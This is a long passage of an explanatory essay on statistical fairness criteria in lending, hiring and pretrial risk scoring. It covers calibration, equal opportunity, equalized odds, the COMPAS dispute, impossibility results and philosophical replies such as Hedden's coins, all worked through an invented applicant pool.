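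An official can use a single threshold to discriminate even when the groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. In both groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores the same information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants.

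Careless measurement can have a similar effect. A later, longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, gives an example from diabetes screening in the United States. It compares accurate risk estimates for Asian patients with estimates from a model built on noisy records of their age and body mass index. The noisy estimates were still calibrated, but they were closer to the group's average risk, which was well above the 1.5% screening threshold. The share of Asian patients above the threshold rose from 81% to 97%, so more would have had unnecessary tests.

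These examples show that calibration and a common threshold are not enough to prove that a selector treats equally qualified people equally. An auditor who sees only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell whether a score is coarse by design, and needs to know what other information the selector had or could easily have collected. The examples do not count against a selector who uses the most accurate score available. The lender who looks only at neighborhoods does not do this, and loses money by ignoring useful information.

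Fairness also depends on how much information a selector collects. An applicant with a short credit history may get a score of 0.5 only because the lender knows little about him. More information might move his score to 0.9 or 0.1, but collecting it costs money, and the lender may not find it worthwhile for a small group.

### Should the score include group membership?

The most accurate score sometimes depends on a candidate's group. In the same diabetes research, Asian patients were more likely to have the disease than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model that left out race therefore underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. A doctor who used this model to screen everyone with a predicted risk above 1.5% would in effect apply two thresholds for actual risk, about 1% for white patients and about 3% for Asian patients.

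Sex has a similar effect on COMPAS scores. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or more would hold women to a stricter standard than men.

Including group membership in the score is different from using a separate threshold for each group. The employer who hired everyone with a Kelley estimate above 107 required a higher test score from Ben than from Anna, but treated people with the same estimate alike. If the employer had required an estimate of 107 from Anna's group and 104 from Ben's, someone with an estimate of 105 would have been hired from Ben's group but not from Anna's. A ban on using group membership rules out both practices, even though the first keeps one threshold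 for everyone.

Leaving group membership out of a prediction does no harm if including it would not make the prediction more accurate. Adding race to Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model of violent reoffending in Broward County did not improve its predictions. In other cases, a selector may be able to replace group membership with better information about each person. But if group membership still improves the estimates near the threshold, a selector who ignores it will make worse decisions on average.

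Whether to use race or sex in a score depends on more than accuracy and legal limits. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues warn that race-specific medical scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that sex-specific scores could make people trust the courts less.

The argument from accuracy also doesn't always favor the disadvantaged group. Adjusting for accuracy lowers the estimated risk for women awaiting trial, but it also lowers the estimate of Ben's ability. Anyone who supports the first adjustment only because it is accurate has to accept the second. The medical example has a further justification that hiring lacks, because a better estimate helps the patient decide whether a test is worthwhile. Ben and Anna are competing for a job, and a more accurate estimate of Ben's ability may benefit only the employer and Anna.

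## How can qualified people in every group get the same chance of selection?

Even with accurate estimates and a common threshold, qualified people in one group can have a lower chance of selection than qualified people in another. Equal opportunity addresses this by requiring the true positive rate, P(selected | Y = 1, group), to be the same for every group. It doesn't limit how the selector treats unqualified candidates.

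### From educational testing to machine learning

Cole proposed the rule in a research report in 1972 and a journal article in 1973, and tried it on five invented cases in which 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants competed for 100 places. In one case, the same test score predicted the same performance in both groups, but minority applicants had lower scores on average. A single cutoff accepted 4.5% of minority applicants and 23.9% of majority applicants. Under equal opportunity, the rates were 16.4% and 20.9%, and applicants who would succeed had a 32% chance of selection in both groups.

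In another case, the groups had the same average score and performance, but the test predicted performance less well for minority applicants. The employer's model accepted very few of them, while equal opportunity accepted a larger share of minority applicants than of majority applicants. When a test is bad at finding a group's strongest people, the selector has to accept more of the group to include the same share of its strongest people. The share of selected applicants who would succeed fell from 88% under the employer's model to 81% under equal opportunity, the largest drop in the five cases.

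Cole thought this a small sacrifice and recommended the rule for many colleges and employers. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that Petersen and Novick considered a stricter condition in 1976, which also covers unqualified applicants, but research on such formulas nearly stopped soon afterwards. Cole wrote in 2001 that some 30 years of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds to machine learning under those names. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the stricter equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates.

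A selector who accepted every qualified candidate and nobody else would satisfy both conditions, whatever the groups' base rates. But a selector who rejected everyone would also satisfy them. Hardt and colleagues therefore looked for the rule that satisfies the chosen condition with the smallest loss to the selector.

### Finding the thresholds

Their method keeps the score the same and changes only the thresholds. It starts with a record of past scores and outcomes for each group. For every possible threshold, the selector calculates the group's false positive rate and true positive rate and plots them as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The points form the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody gets in, to the top right, where everybody does. The more informative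 the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where the selector accepts all the qualified candidates and none of the others.

The invented applicant pool has only three scores, so each group's curve has only three points after the bottom left corner:

| Accept everyone who scores | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
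| 0.9 | 13.2% | 72.6% | 3.2% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 or more | 52.6% | 96.8% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
| 0.1 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By drawing lots among candidates with the same score, the selector can also reach any point on the straight lines between these.

To satisfy equal opportunity, a lender with no fixed number of loans would proceed as follows:

1. Choose one true positive rate for all groups, which is a horizontal line across the graph.
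2. Find where the line crosses each group's curve, and read off the threshold at that point.
3. Add up the cost of the resulting mistakes, both loans to people who default and refusals to people who would have repaid.
4. Try other rates until the cost is as low as possible.

The search is fast because, as the rate increases, the loss falls steadily to its lowest value and then rises. A computer can compare the losses at two rates, discard the part of the range beyond the rate with the higher loss, and repeat. Each round removes a third of the range, so less than 2% remains after ten rounds.

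A selector with a fixed number of places does not need to consider the costs, because only one rate, t, fills the places exactly. In the applicant pool, every candidate the selector takes from group A has a score of 0.9, so selecting 620t qualified people takes 620t/0.9 places. In group B, the 200 candidates at 0.9 include 180 qualified people, and the selector finds the rest among those at 0.5, which takes 200 + (380t − 180)/0.5 places in total. A rate of 50% would use 564 places and a rate of 60% would use 709, and the rate that fills all 700 places is 59.4%.

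| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 409 | 291 | 700 |
| Qualified and selected | 368 | 226 | 594 |
| True positive rate | 59.4% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

The common threshold selected 630 qualified people. Equal opportunity selects 36 fewer, and the share of selected candidates who are qualified falls from 90% to 85%.

Qualified individuals still have very different chances. Candidates in group B who score 0.9 are certain of a place, while those in group A with the same score enter a lottery that 82% of them win. The 50 qualified people in group B who score 0.1 have no chance. Equal opportunity equalizes only the average chance of each group's qualified members, so it is a much weaker guarantee than Guion's standard, which compares individuals.

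### Why equalized odds needs random decisions

The lotteries in the applicant pool are necessary only because so many candidates share a score. If scores are finely graded, each group's curve is continuous and crosses the horizontal line somewhere, so one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity.

Equalized odds requires the groups to match on both axes, so they must be at the same point on the graph. Two groups' curves may meet only at the corners, where the selector accepts nobody or everybody, or they may cross at a point that gives the selector a poor tradeoff between accepting qualified people and rejecting unqualified ones. To match the groups at any other point, the selector has to make its decisions about the group with the more informative score as inaccurate as those about the other group.

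Randomness does this. Suppose a lender's best threshold for group B accepts 60% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Group A's scores are more informative, and a threshold that accepts 60% of its good borrowers accepts only 12% of its defaulters. To match group B, the lender could use two thresholds for group A:

| Threshold for group A | Good borrowers accepted | Defaulters accepted |
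|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 5% |
| Lenient | 80% | 35% |
| Either, by the toss of a coin | 60% | 20% |

Applicants above both thresholds always get a loan, and those between the two are approved half of the time. The lender deliberately ignores that some people in between are better risks than others and gives them all the same chance.

In the applicant pool, equal opportunity happens to come close to equalized odds, with false positive rates of 10.8% in group A and 10.6% in group B. To close this gap, the selector could reject two of group B's 200 candidates at 0.9 and accept a few more at 0.5. The number of qualified people selected would fall only from 594 to 593, but it would be hard to explain to the two rejected candidates how the change benefited anyone.

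Selectors can avoid most of this by tolerating small differences. They can rarely avoid such differences anyway, because thresholds that equalize the rates exactly in a sample of past candidates will produce slightly different rates among new applicants. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) let the true positive rates differ by a small amount that the lender fixes in advance. They also cap the share of defaulters who get loans, and look for the rule that refuses the fewest good borrowers within both limits. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), a tolerance of five percentage points was enough to satisfy equalized odds without any random decisions.

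Cruz and Hardt also tested whether more elaborate methods do better. Since 2016, many researchers have tried to equalize error rates by altering the data a model learns from or the way it learns. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from a large American census survey, and compared how accurate each was and how far it departed from equalized odds. They then took the most accurate model and gave it a separate threshold for each group. At every level of departure from equalized odds, this simple method was at least as accurate as all the others, within the margin of error. The test covered data in tables, such as age, education and income, so the result may not carry over to images or text.

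This is good evidence that a selector who wants equal error rates should first build the most accurate score it can and then adjust the thresholds. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that it doesn't show that selectors should want equal error rates.

### American credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the borrowers were Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Borrowers counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

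At the time, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best interest rates, and about 82% of people at that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which means one default cancels the profit from about 4.6 borrowers who repay. With no fairness condition, this lender makes the most money by setting each racial group's cutoff at the score where 82% of people repay. The table compares the other rules with that maximum profit.

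| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Race-blind: one score cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule lost almost no profit, but under it Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian borrowers who would have repaid. Equal opportunity removed this difference and lost 7.2% of the profit. Demographic parity lost more than four times as much because it ignores who would repay.

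Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers. The lender could still use that accuracy to avoid white defaulters under equal opportunity, but equalized odds required it to judge every group as inaccurately as the group for which the scores were least accurate. It also lent more cautiously under equalized odds, so good borrowers of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

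These percentages are a historical illustration, not a forecast of what any lender would lose today. They depend on one company's scores in one year, on the assumed break-even point, and on counting a default on any account. Such defaults were far more common than defaults on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the rate was about 18% for any account and about 2% for a new loan.

### Who pays for uncertainty?

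Hardt and colleagues argue that their conditions move the "burden of uncertainty" from the candidates to the decision maker. If a lender uses the same threshold for every group and knows little about a small one, it can refuse most of that group's good borrowers and lose little. Under equal opportunity, it must lower the group's threshold until it accepts the same share of good borrowers as in other groups, and it pays for the extra defaults. The lender can reduce this cost by collecting better information, which the applicants cannot do.

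Cole made much the same argument in 1972, writing that applicants would rightly blame an institution that failed to find a good predictor for their group. Equalized odds gives a lender an even stronger incentive to find one, because ignorance about one small group forces the lender to make worse decisions about all its customers.

The argument is convincing about incentives, but the decision maker bears less of the burden than it implies. The common approval rate for good borrowers that is cheapest for the lender lies between the rates it would have chosen for each group separately, so some good borrowers in the best-served group lose their loans. Some of the additional people who get loans default and suffer for it.

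Candidates lose even more when the number of places is fixed. In the applicant pool, moving from the common threshold to equal opportunity means that 46 qualified people in group B gain places and 82 qualified people in group A lose them. The selector ends up with 36 fewer qualified people. The 82 people who lose their places are no more able to improve the score than anyone in group B.

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) gives an extreme example of how equal opportunity can reduce the number of people a program helps. A special program has 100 places for two groups of 1,000 children, and 100 children in each group would benefit from it. The school's records identify all 100 of these children in the first group. In the second group the records are useless, so every child gets the same score, a 0.1 probability of benefiting. A common threshold gives all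 the places to the 100 children in the first group who would benefit. Equal opportunity gives 9 places to the first group and 91 to the second, where about 9 of the 91 children benefit. Both groups then have a true positive rate of about 9%, and the program helps about 18 children instead of 100.

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large compared with the best possible result. They propose counting only the qualified people whom the selector could have reached by giving every place to their group. In the example, that is 100 children in the first group and 10 in the second. Reaching the same share of these children in each group means giving each group 50 places, which helps 55 children. With two groups, this version always selects at least half as many qualified people as the best rule without a fairness condition.

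However, their proposal shifts part of the burden back onto the children. It no longer counts the 90 qualified children in the second group whom the school could never have identified, even though the school keeps the poor records. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the school could have kept better ones. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only after the selector has done what it can to collect better data.

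### Different causes, identical statistics

Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend only on candidates' groups, their outcomes, and their scores or the decisions about them. Outsiders with this data can easily check both criteria, but Hardt and colleagues prove that such data cannot always show whether a score is unfair.

Their proof compares two imaginary lenders. In both cases, 88% of group A and 12% of group B would repay.

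The first lender knows each applicant's financial record and the language they speak at home. The record reflects whether the person will repay, and is related to their group only through that. The language reveals only the group. The most accurate score starts from the record, then adds one point for members of group A and subtracts one for members of group B. Most people would call this profiling. The lender can avoid it by ignoring the language, and a score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds.

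The second lender scores applicants only by wealth, which determines their chance of repaying. Members of group A tend to be richer. Wealth is the most accurate score and treats equally wealthy people alike, but it violates equalized odds. To correct this, the lender would have to subtract a point from everyone in group A and add one for everyone in group B.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
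| Most accurate score | Financial record, adjusted for group | Wealth |
| Score that satisfies equalized odds | Financial record | Wealth, adjusted for group |

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that groups, outcomes and both kinds of score have exactly the same statistical pattern in the two cases. For example, an auditor might see an applicant from group A with a score of 1.5 and a 95% chance of repaying, and one from group B with a score of −0.5 and a 27% chance. The first lender could have produced these scores by taking two identical financial records, each worth 0.5, and adjusting them for group. The second could have produced them by measuring the applicants' wealth.

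Any test that uses only these data must give the same result for both lenders. Seeing the records, languages and wealth figures wouldn't be enough either, unless the auditor also knew which of them cause repayment and which are only correlated with it.

Unequal true positive rates therefore justify investigating a selector but don't prove discrimination, and equal rates don't prove that a selector is fair. Hardt and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. It weakens Cole's argument less, since both lenders give good borrowers in group B a worse chance and the argument doesn't depend on how that inequality arose.

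### When every lender is fair but the market is not

Most people can apply to more than one lender or employer, so they care whether at least one accepts them. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, therefore extend equal opportunity to require that qualified people in every group be equally likely to receive at least one offer. They show that lenders can together violate this condition even when each lender satisfies equal opportunity on its own.

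Suppose two lenders each accept 80% of the good borrowers in both groups. For group A, each lender has its own data and model, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same model from an outside company.

| Good borrowers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by each lender | 80% | 80% |
| Refused by both | 4% | 20% |
| Accepted by at least one | 96% | 80% |

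In group A, a good borrower whom one lender refuses usually gets a loan from the other, so both lenders refuse only 4% of good borrowers (20% of 20%). In group B, both lenders refuse the same 20%. The gap between the groups is therefore 16 percentage points, or β(1 − β) if each lender refuses a share β of the good borrowers in each group. The gap can be as large as β if the lenders never refuse the same good borrower in group A, which is possible only when β is at most one half.

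The same gap can appear without a shared model. If both lenders consider everyone in group A, but each member of group B can apply to only one of them, good borrowers in group A have two chances and those in group B have one.

Making one lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose one lender serves both groups and accepts every good borrower in group A but only 90% of those in group B. A second lender serves only group B and never makes a mistake, so every good borrower can get a loan somewhere. If the first lender satisfies equal opportunity by lowering its acceptance rate for good borrowers in group A to 90%, a tenth of them can no longer get a loan, and nobody in group B is better off.

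Gradwohl and colleagues tested for this effect using about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. The data did not include race or sex, so the groups were people with and without a mortgage. They trained pairs of simple models to act as competing lenders and adjusted each model toward equal opportunity. When the models were trained on 300 loans and competed for the same borrowers, the adjustment widened the joint gap in more than 70% of runs. With 100,000 loans, it did so in 16% to 30% of runs. The gaps could be very small: in one run they highlighted, the joint gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiments show that the effect occurs with real loan data, but not that it is large.

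Evidence suggests that different employers' hiring decisions can be closely related. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers that all used the screening company pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation in which each employer interviews a quarter of applicants and picks a language model at random to rank them. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants independently at random. Neither study measured who was qualified, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for all the jobs.

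Related decisions also don't by themselves make a market unfair between groups. In the example of the two lenders, the gap arises because their mistakes coincide more often in group B than in group A. If both lenders bought the same model for everyone, 80% of good borrowers in each group would get an offer, and the market would satisfy equal opportunity at a lower level. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that a single shared algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many separate algorithms are to share the same bias, but that separate algorithms can exclude the group's members in many other ways.

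A regulator who audits lenders one at a time will miss a gap that appears only when their decisions are combined, because each lender passes its own audit. To find the gap, the regulator needs records that track the same applicants across lenders, and some way to learn which of the applicants refused by every lender would have repaid.

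## Why can one threshold leave qualified people with unequal chances?

Under the common threshold, the selector accepts everyone in the invented applicant pool who scores 0.9 and rejects everyone else. The true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people accepted, is 72.6% in group A and 47.4% in group B. Applicants with the same score get the same decision, but qualified people in group A are about one and a half times as likely to get a place as those in group B.

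The gap comes from how the qualified people in each group score:

| Score | Group A: qualified | Share of A's qualified | Group B: qualified | Share of B's qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 72.6% | 180 | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 24.2% | 150 | 39.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 3.2% | 50 | 13.2% |

More than half of group B's qualified people score 0.5 or less, which is too low for a place. To give qualified people in both groups the same 59.4% chance of a place, the selector has to reject about 91 group A candidates who score 0.9 and accept about 91 group B candidates who score 0.5.

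### Infra-marginality

A selector's standard is the lowest score that still gets someone in, which is called the margin. The true positive rate is an average over all of a group's qualified people, many of whom score far from the margin. Such averages are called infra-marginal, and the legal scholar Ian Ayres pointed out in 2002 that they are poor tests of discrimination.

With calibrated scores, the expected number of qualified people in any set of candidates is the sum of their scores. For each group, therefore,

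true positive rate = (sum of the scores of selected candidates) / (sum of the scores of all candidates).

For group B, the rate is 180/380, or 47.4%. The denominator includes qualified people who have no chance of a place. Suppose a recruitment drive attracts another 500 group B candidates who score 0.1. Fifty of them are qualified, so the rate drops to 180/430, or 41.9%, even though the selector has kept the same standard and made the same decisions about the original candidates.

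Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more people, most of them Black, with minor drug offenses, and judges release them all before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning the share of harmless defendants whom judges detain, would then improve even though the policy arguably hurts Black people.

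A selector can make more mistakes about one group even when it is just as good at telling that group's members apart. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a 25% threshold to all defendants in Broward County, the false positive rate for violent crime was much higher for Black defendants. Yet given one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, their model ranked the reoffender as riskier 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants. The false positive rates differed because 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violence.

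The researchers then deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less accurate by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the model ranked pairs of Black defendants correctly 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A selector can therefore sometimes close a gap in error rates by making its predictions less accurate. This weakens Hardt and colleagues' argument that requiring equal error rates pushes selectors to collect better data.

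A rule that equalizes error rates has to depart from the common threshold somewhere. In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure this departure as the share of people whose decision changes. Equal opportunity in the applicant pool changes the decision for 182 of 2,000 people, or 9.1%. In the paper's experiments on simulated and real data, putting more weight on a group criterion such as demographic parity often increased the departure.

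Biswas and colleagues call this departure "infra-marginality", though the word originally meant something else. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) uses it for a political outlook that accepts differences between groups as legitimate. The original sense is purely arithmetic. The true positive rates in the applicant pool are 72.6% and 47.4% whether group B's lower scores come from less effort or from worse schools.

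### The same conflict in the 1970s

Sawyer and colleagues described this conflict in 1976, in a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote. They contrast "equal treatment for equal prediction" with "equal selection for equal success". The first is the idea behind Guion's standard and the common threshold, and the second is Cole's rule. A selector who follows either one will generally violate the other.

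R. L. Thorndike had already written that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups "will always be in conflict". Thorndike's own version of group fairness gives each group places in proportion to its number of qualified people. In the applicant pool, that means 434 places for group A and 266 for group B.

"Always" was too strong, as Richard Darlington proved in 1971 by restating the rival definitions as correlations. Write g for the correlation between group and performance, and v for the correlation between test score and performance. Each definition then fixes how strongly a fair test's scores may be correlated with group:

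| Definition of a fair test | Correlation between group and score | If g = 0.2 and v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same score predicts the same performance in every group (T. Anne Cleary) | g / v | 0.4 |
| Selections are proportional to successes (Thorndike) | g | 0.2 |
| Among people who perform equally well, group has no bearing on the score | g × v | 0.1 |

Cleary's definition corresponds to equal prediction, and the definition in the last row is closest to equal success. The two agree only if g/v = gv, or g(1 − v²) = 0. This requires either that performance is unrelated to group (g = 0) or that the test predicts performance perfectly (v = 1). The less accurately the test predicts performance, the further apart the definitions are. Thorndike's definition lies between the other two, and Darlington remarked that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

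Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Cleary's definition and the last one can be restated this way only if group, score and performance jointly follow a bell curve. A group label that is either A or B cannot strictly follow a bell curve, so Darlington's proof is only a guide to cases like the applicant pool. But his two exceptions also appear in exact results from 2016 and 2017.

### The identity behind the COMPAS dispute

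Those results can be understood by counting a selector's mistakes. Suppose a group has N candidates and a base rate of p.

1. The selector accepts N × p × TPR qualified people, where TPR is the true positive rate.
2. If precision is 90%, one unqualified person gets in for every nine qualified ones. In general, the number of unqualified people accepted is the number of qualified people accepted times (1 − precision)/precision.
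3. The group has N × (1 − p) unqualified people in total.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number in step 2 divided by the number in step 3:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

Under the common threshold, precision is 90% in both groups of the applicant pool. The formula gives 1.63 × 0.111 × 0.726 = 13.2% for group A and 0.61 × 0.111 × 0.474 = 3.2% for group B. Both results match a direct count.

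The term p/(1 − p) is the number of qualified people for each unqualified one. If it differs between two groups and the selector makes some false positives, the groups must also differ in at least one of precision, true positive rate and false positive rate.

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) uses this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In this case, "selected" means labeled high-risk, and "qualified" means reoffending. ProPublica had objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, meaning it had equal precision.

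Both were right about the numbers. In the records of 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p), the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders, was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If the tool had had equal precision in both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found large gaps when the cutoff for "high-risk" was 7 on a ten-point scale instead of ProPublica's 4, which some critics had called too low.

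Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill, never passed, that would have required tools for pretrial decisions to have equal error rates across groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool can meet that requirement only if its high-risk label is less reliable for one group than for another.

### When does the conflict vanish?

Chouldechova's result concerns precision, which a common threshold can leave unequal even when the scores are calibrated. If the selector had 1,300 places and accepted everyone who scored 0.5 or more, precision would be 75% in group A and 66% in group B.

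Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore studied the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They asked when a score can meet three conditions:

- It is calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that 90% of people at 0.9 are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in each group.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

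They proved that this is possible only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people. In a calibrated group, the average score of all candidates equals the base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups with different proportions of qualified people. Qualified people can have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people can too, only if every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. In the applicant pool, qualified people average 0.78 in group A and 0.64 in group B, while unqualified people average 0.36 in group A and 0.22 in group B.

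Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The same problem arises when a human judge replaces the algorithm. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker substitute for calibration that can hold together with equalized odds in ordinary cases, but a selector who relies on it gives up the guarantee that a score of 0.9 means the same chance in every group.

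These theorems rule out a more demanding set of conditions than a common threshold and equal opportunity alone. A common threshold gives equal opportunity exactly when the same share of each group's qualified people score above it. Perfect prediction ensures this, and so does an identical distribution of scores in the two groups. Otherwise, the shares match only by coincidence.

A single threshold can happen to give qualified people in two groups equal chances even when the groups' base rates differ. Suppose group B were a copy of group A plus 1,000 people who score 0. Its base rate would be 31% instead of 62%, but a threshold of 0.9 would still select 450 of its 620 qualified people, the same 72.6% as in group A. The false positive rates would differ, at 13.2% in group A and 3.6% in group B.

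Even when two groups have the same base rate, informative scores can give them very different true positive rates, as Brian Hedden showed with an example about coins. Giving everyone the same score would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions when base rates are equal, but that score would be useless for choosing between candidates.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly sent to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. For simplicity, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

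| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Room 2 has more close calls, so the predictor makes more mistakes there. It treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden calls the predictor perfectly fair, although it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including equal true positive rates, equal precision and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

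One counterexample is enough for that conclusion, but the conclusion applies only to predictions, not to what people do with them. Hedden suggests that the best response to an injustice may be to keep an accurate prediction and apply different thresholds to different groups. A lender could therefore accept the whole argument and still choose borrowers by equal opportunity. Hedden also grants that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, though they aren't unfair in themselves.

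### Replies to Hedden

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates only as evidence, which is compatible with Hedden's position. Hellman's measure, as Hedden describes it, is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the selector rejects. If the ratio differs between groups, the selector may be weighing the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. Under the common threshold in the applicant pool, the ratio is about 0.48 in group A and 0.06 in group B. This makes it look as if the selector is far more worried about accepting an unqualified person from group B, although the standard is the same for both groups. The difference is a reason to investigate, but infra-marginality may explain it.

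*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects to the coin example. A researcher can learn one coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times, but cannot rerun a person's life. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow many similar people and assign the group's rate to the individual. The paper argues that such predictions may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Equal error rates might then be necessary to make the practice fair, even though they are unnecessary for coins.

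This shows that Hedden's verdict on coins doesn't automatically carry over to loans. But everyone whom a lender scores from other people's records has the right to be treated as an individual, whichever group they are in. An objection based on that right applies to this kind of scoring in general, and it would take a further argument to show that error rates should be equal between groups. Hedden also has a second version of the case, in which the scores come from any calibrated algorithm that predicts something like loan default, and only the assignment of people to rooms is random. The predictor still seems fair to both rooms.

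A defender of equalized odds can also question whether anyone in Hedden's rooms is "qualified" before the toss. A coin labeled 0.6 that happens to land heads was no better than one with the same label that landed tails. If being qualified means having a certain chance of success, the predictor does treat equally qualified people alike. But with many real qualifications, an applicant may already have the skill that a job requires, and a score of 0.5 then reflects only what the employer doesn't know. On this view, unequal true positive rates matter because the employer's ignorance leads it to reject people who already have the skill more often in one group than in another.

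The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show that equal error rates are always required. Suppose the coins have already landed and are hidden under cups. Each person now definitely has heads or tails, and the labels reflect only the predictor's ignorance. The true positive rates are still 90% and 60%, yet it is hard to see what anyone in Room 2 could complain about. The case is innocent because people were assigned to rooms at random, so being in Room 2 did nothing to weaken the evidence about anyone. Hedden acknowledges that race and sex are different, because they affect both people's lives and the information selectors have about them.

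*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes a common defense of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, on the grounds that each person belongs to many groups. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race, but women reoffended less often than men with the same score, so a score of seven did not mean the same for a Black woman as for a Black man. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that violating calibration is unfair only in some cases, and that the same is true of unequal error rates.

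One of Hedden's examples raises a problem for calibration too. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in one room have a 0.1 chance of heads and those in the other have a 0.3 chance. A predictor can then be calibrated only if it scores people by their room. Hedden would accept such scoring rather than give up calibration, but people who object to judging Ben by his group's average probably would not accept it.

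### What is a candidate owed?

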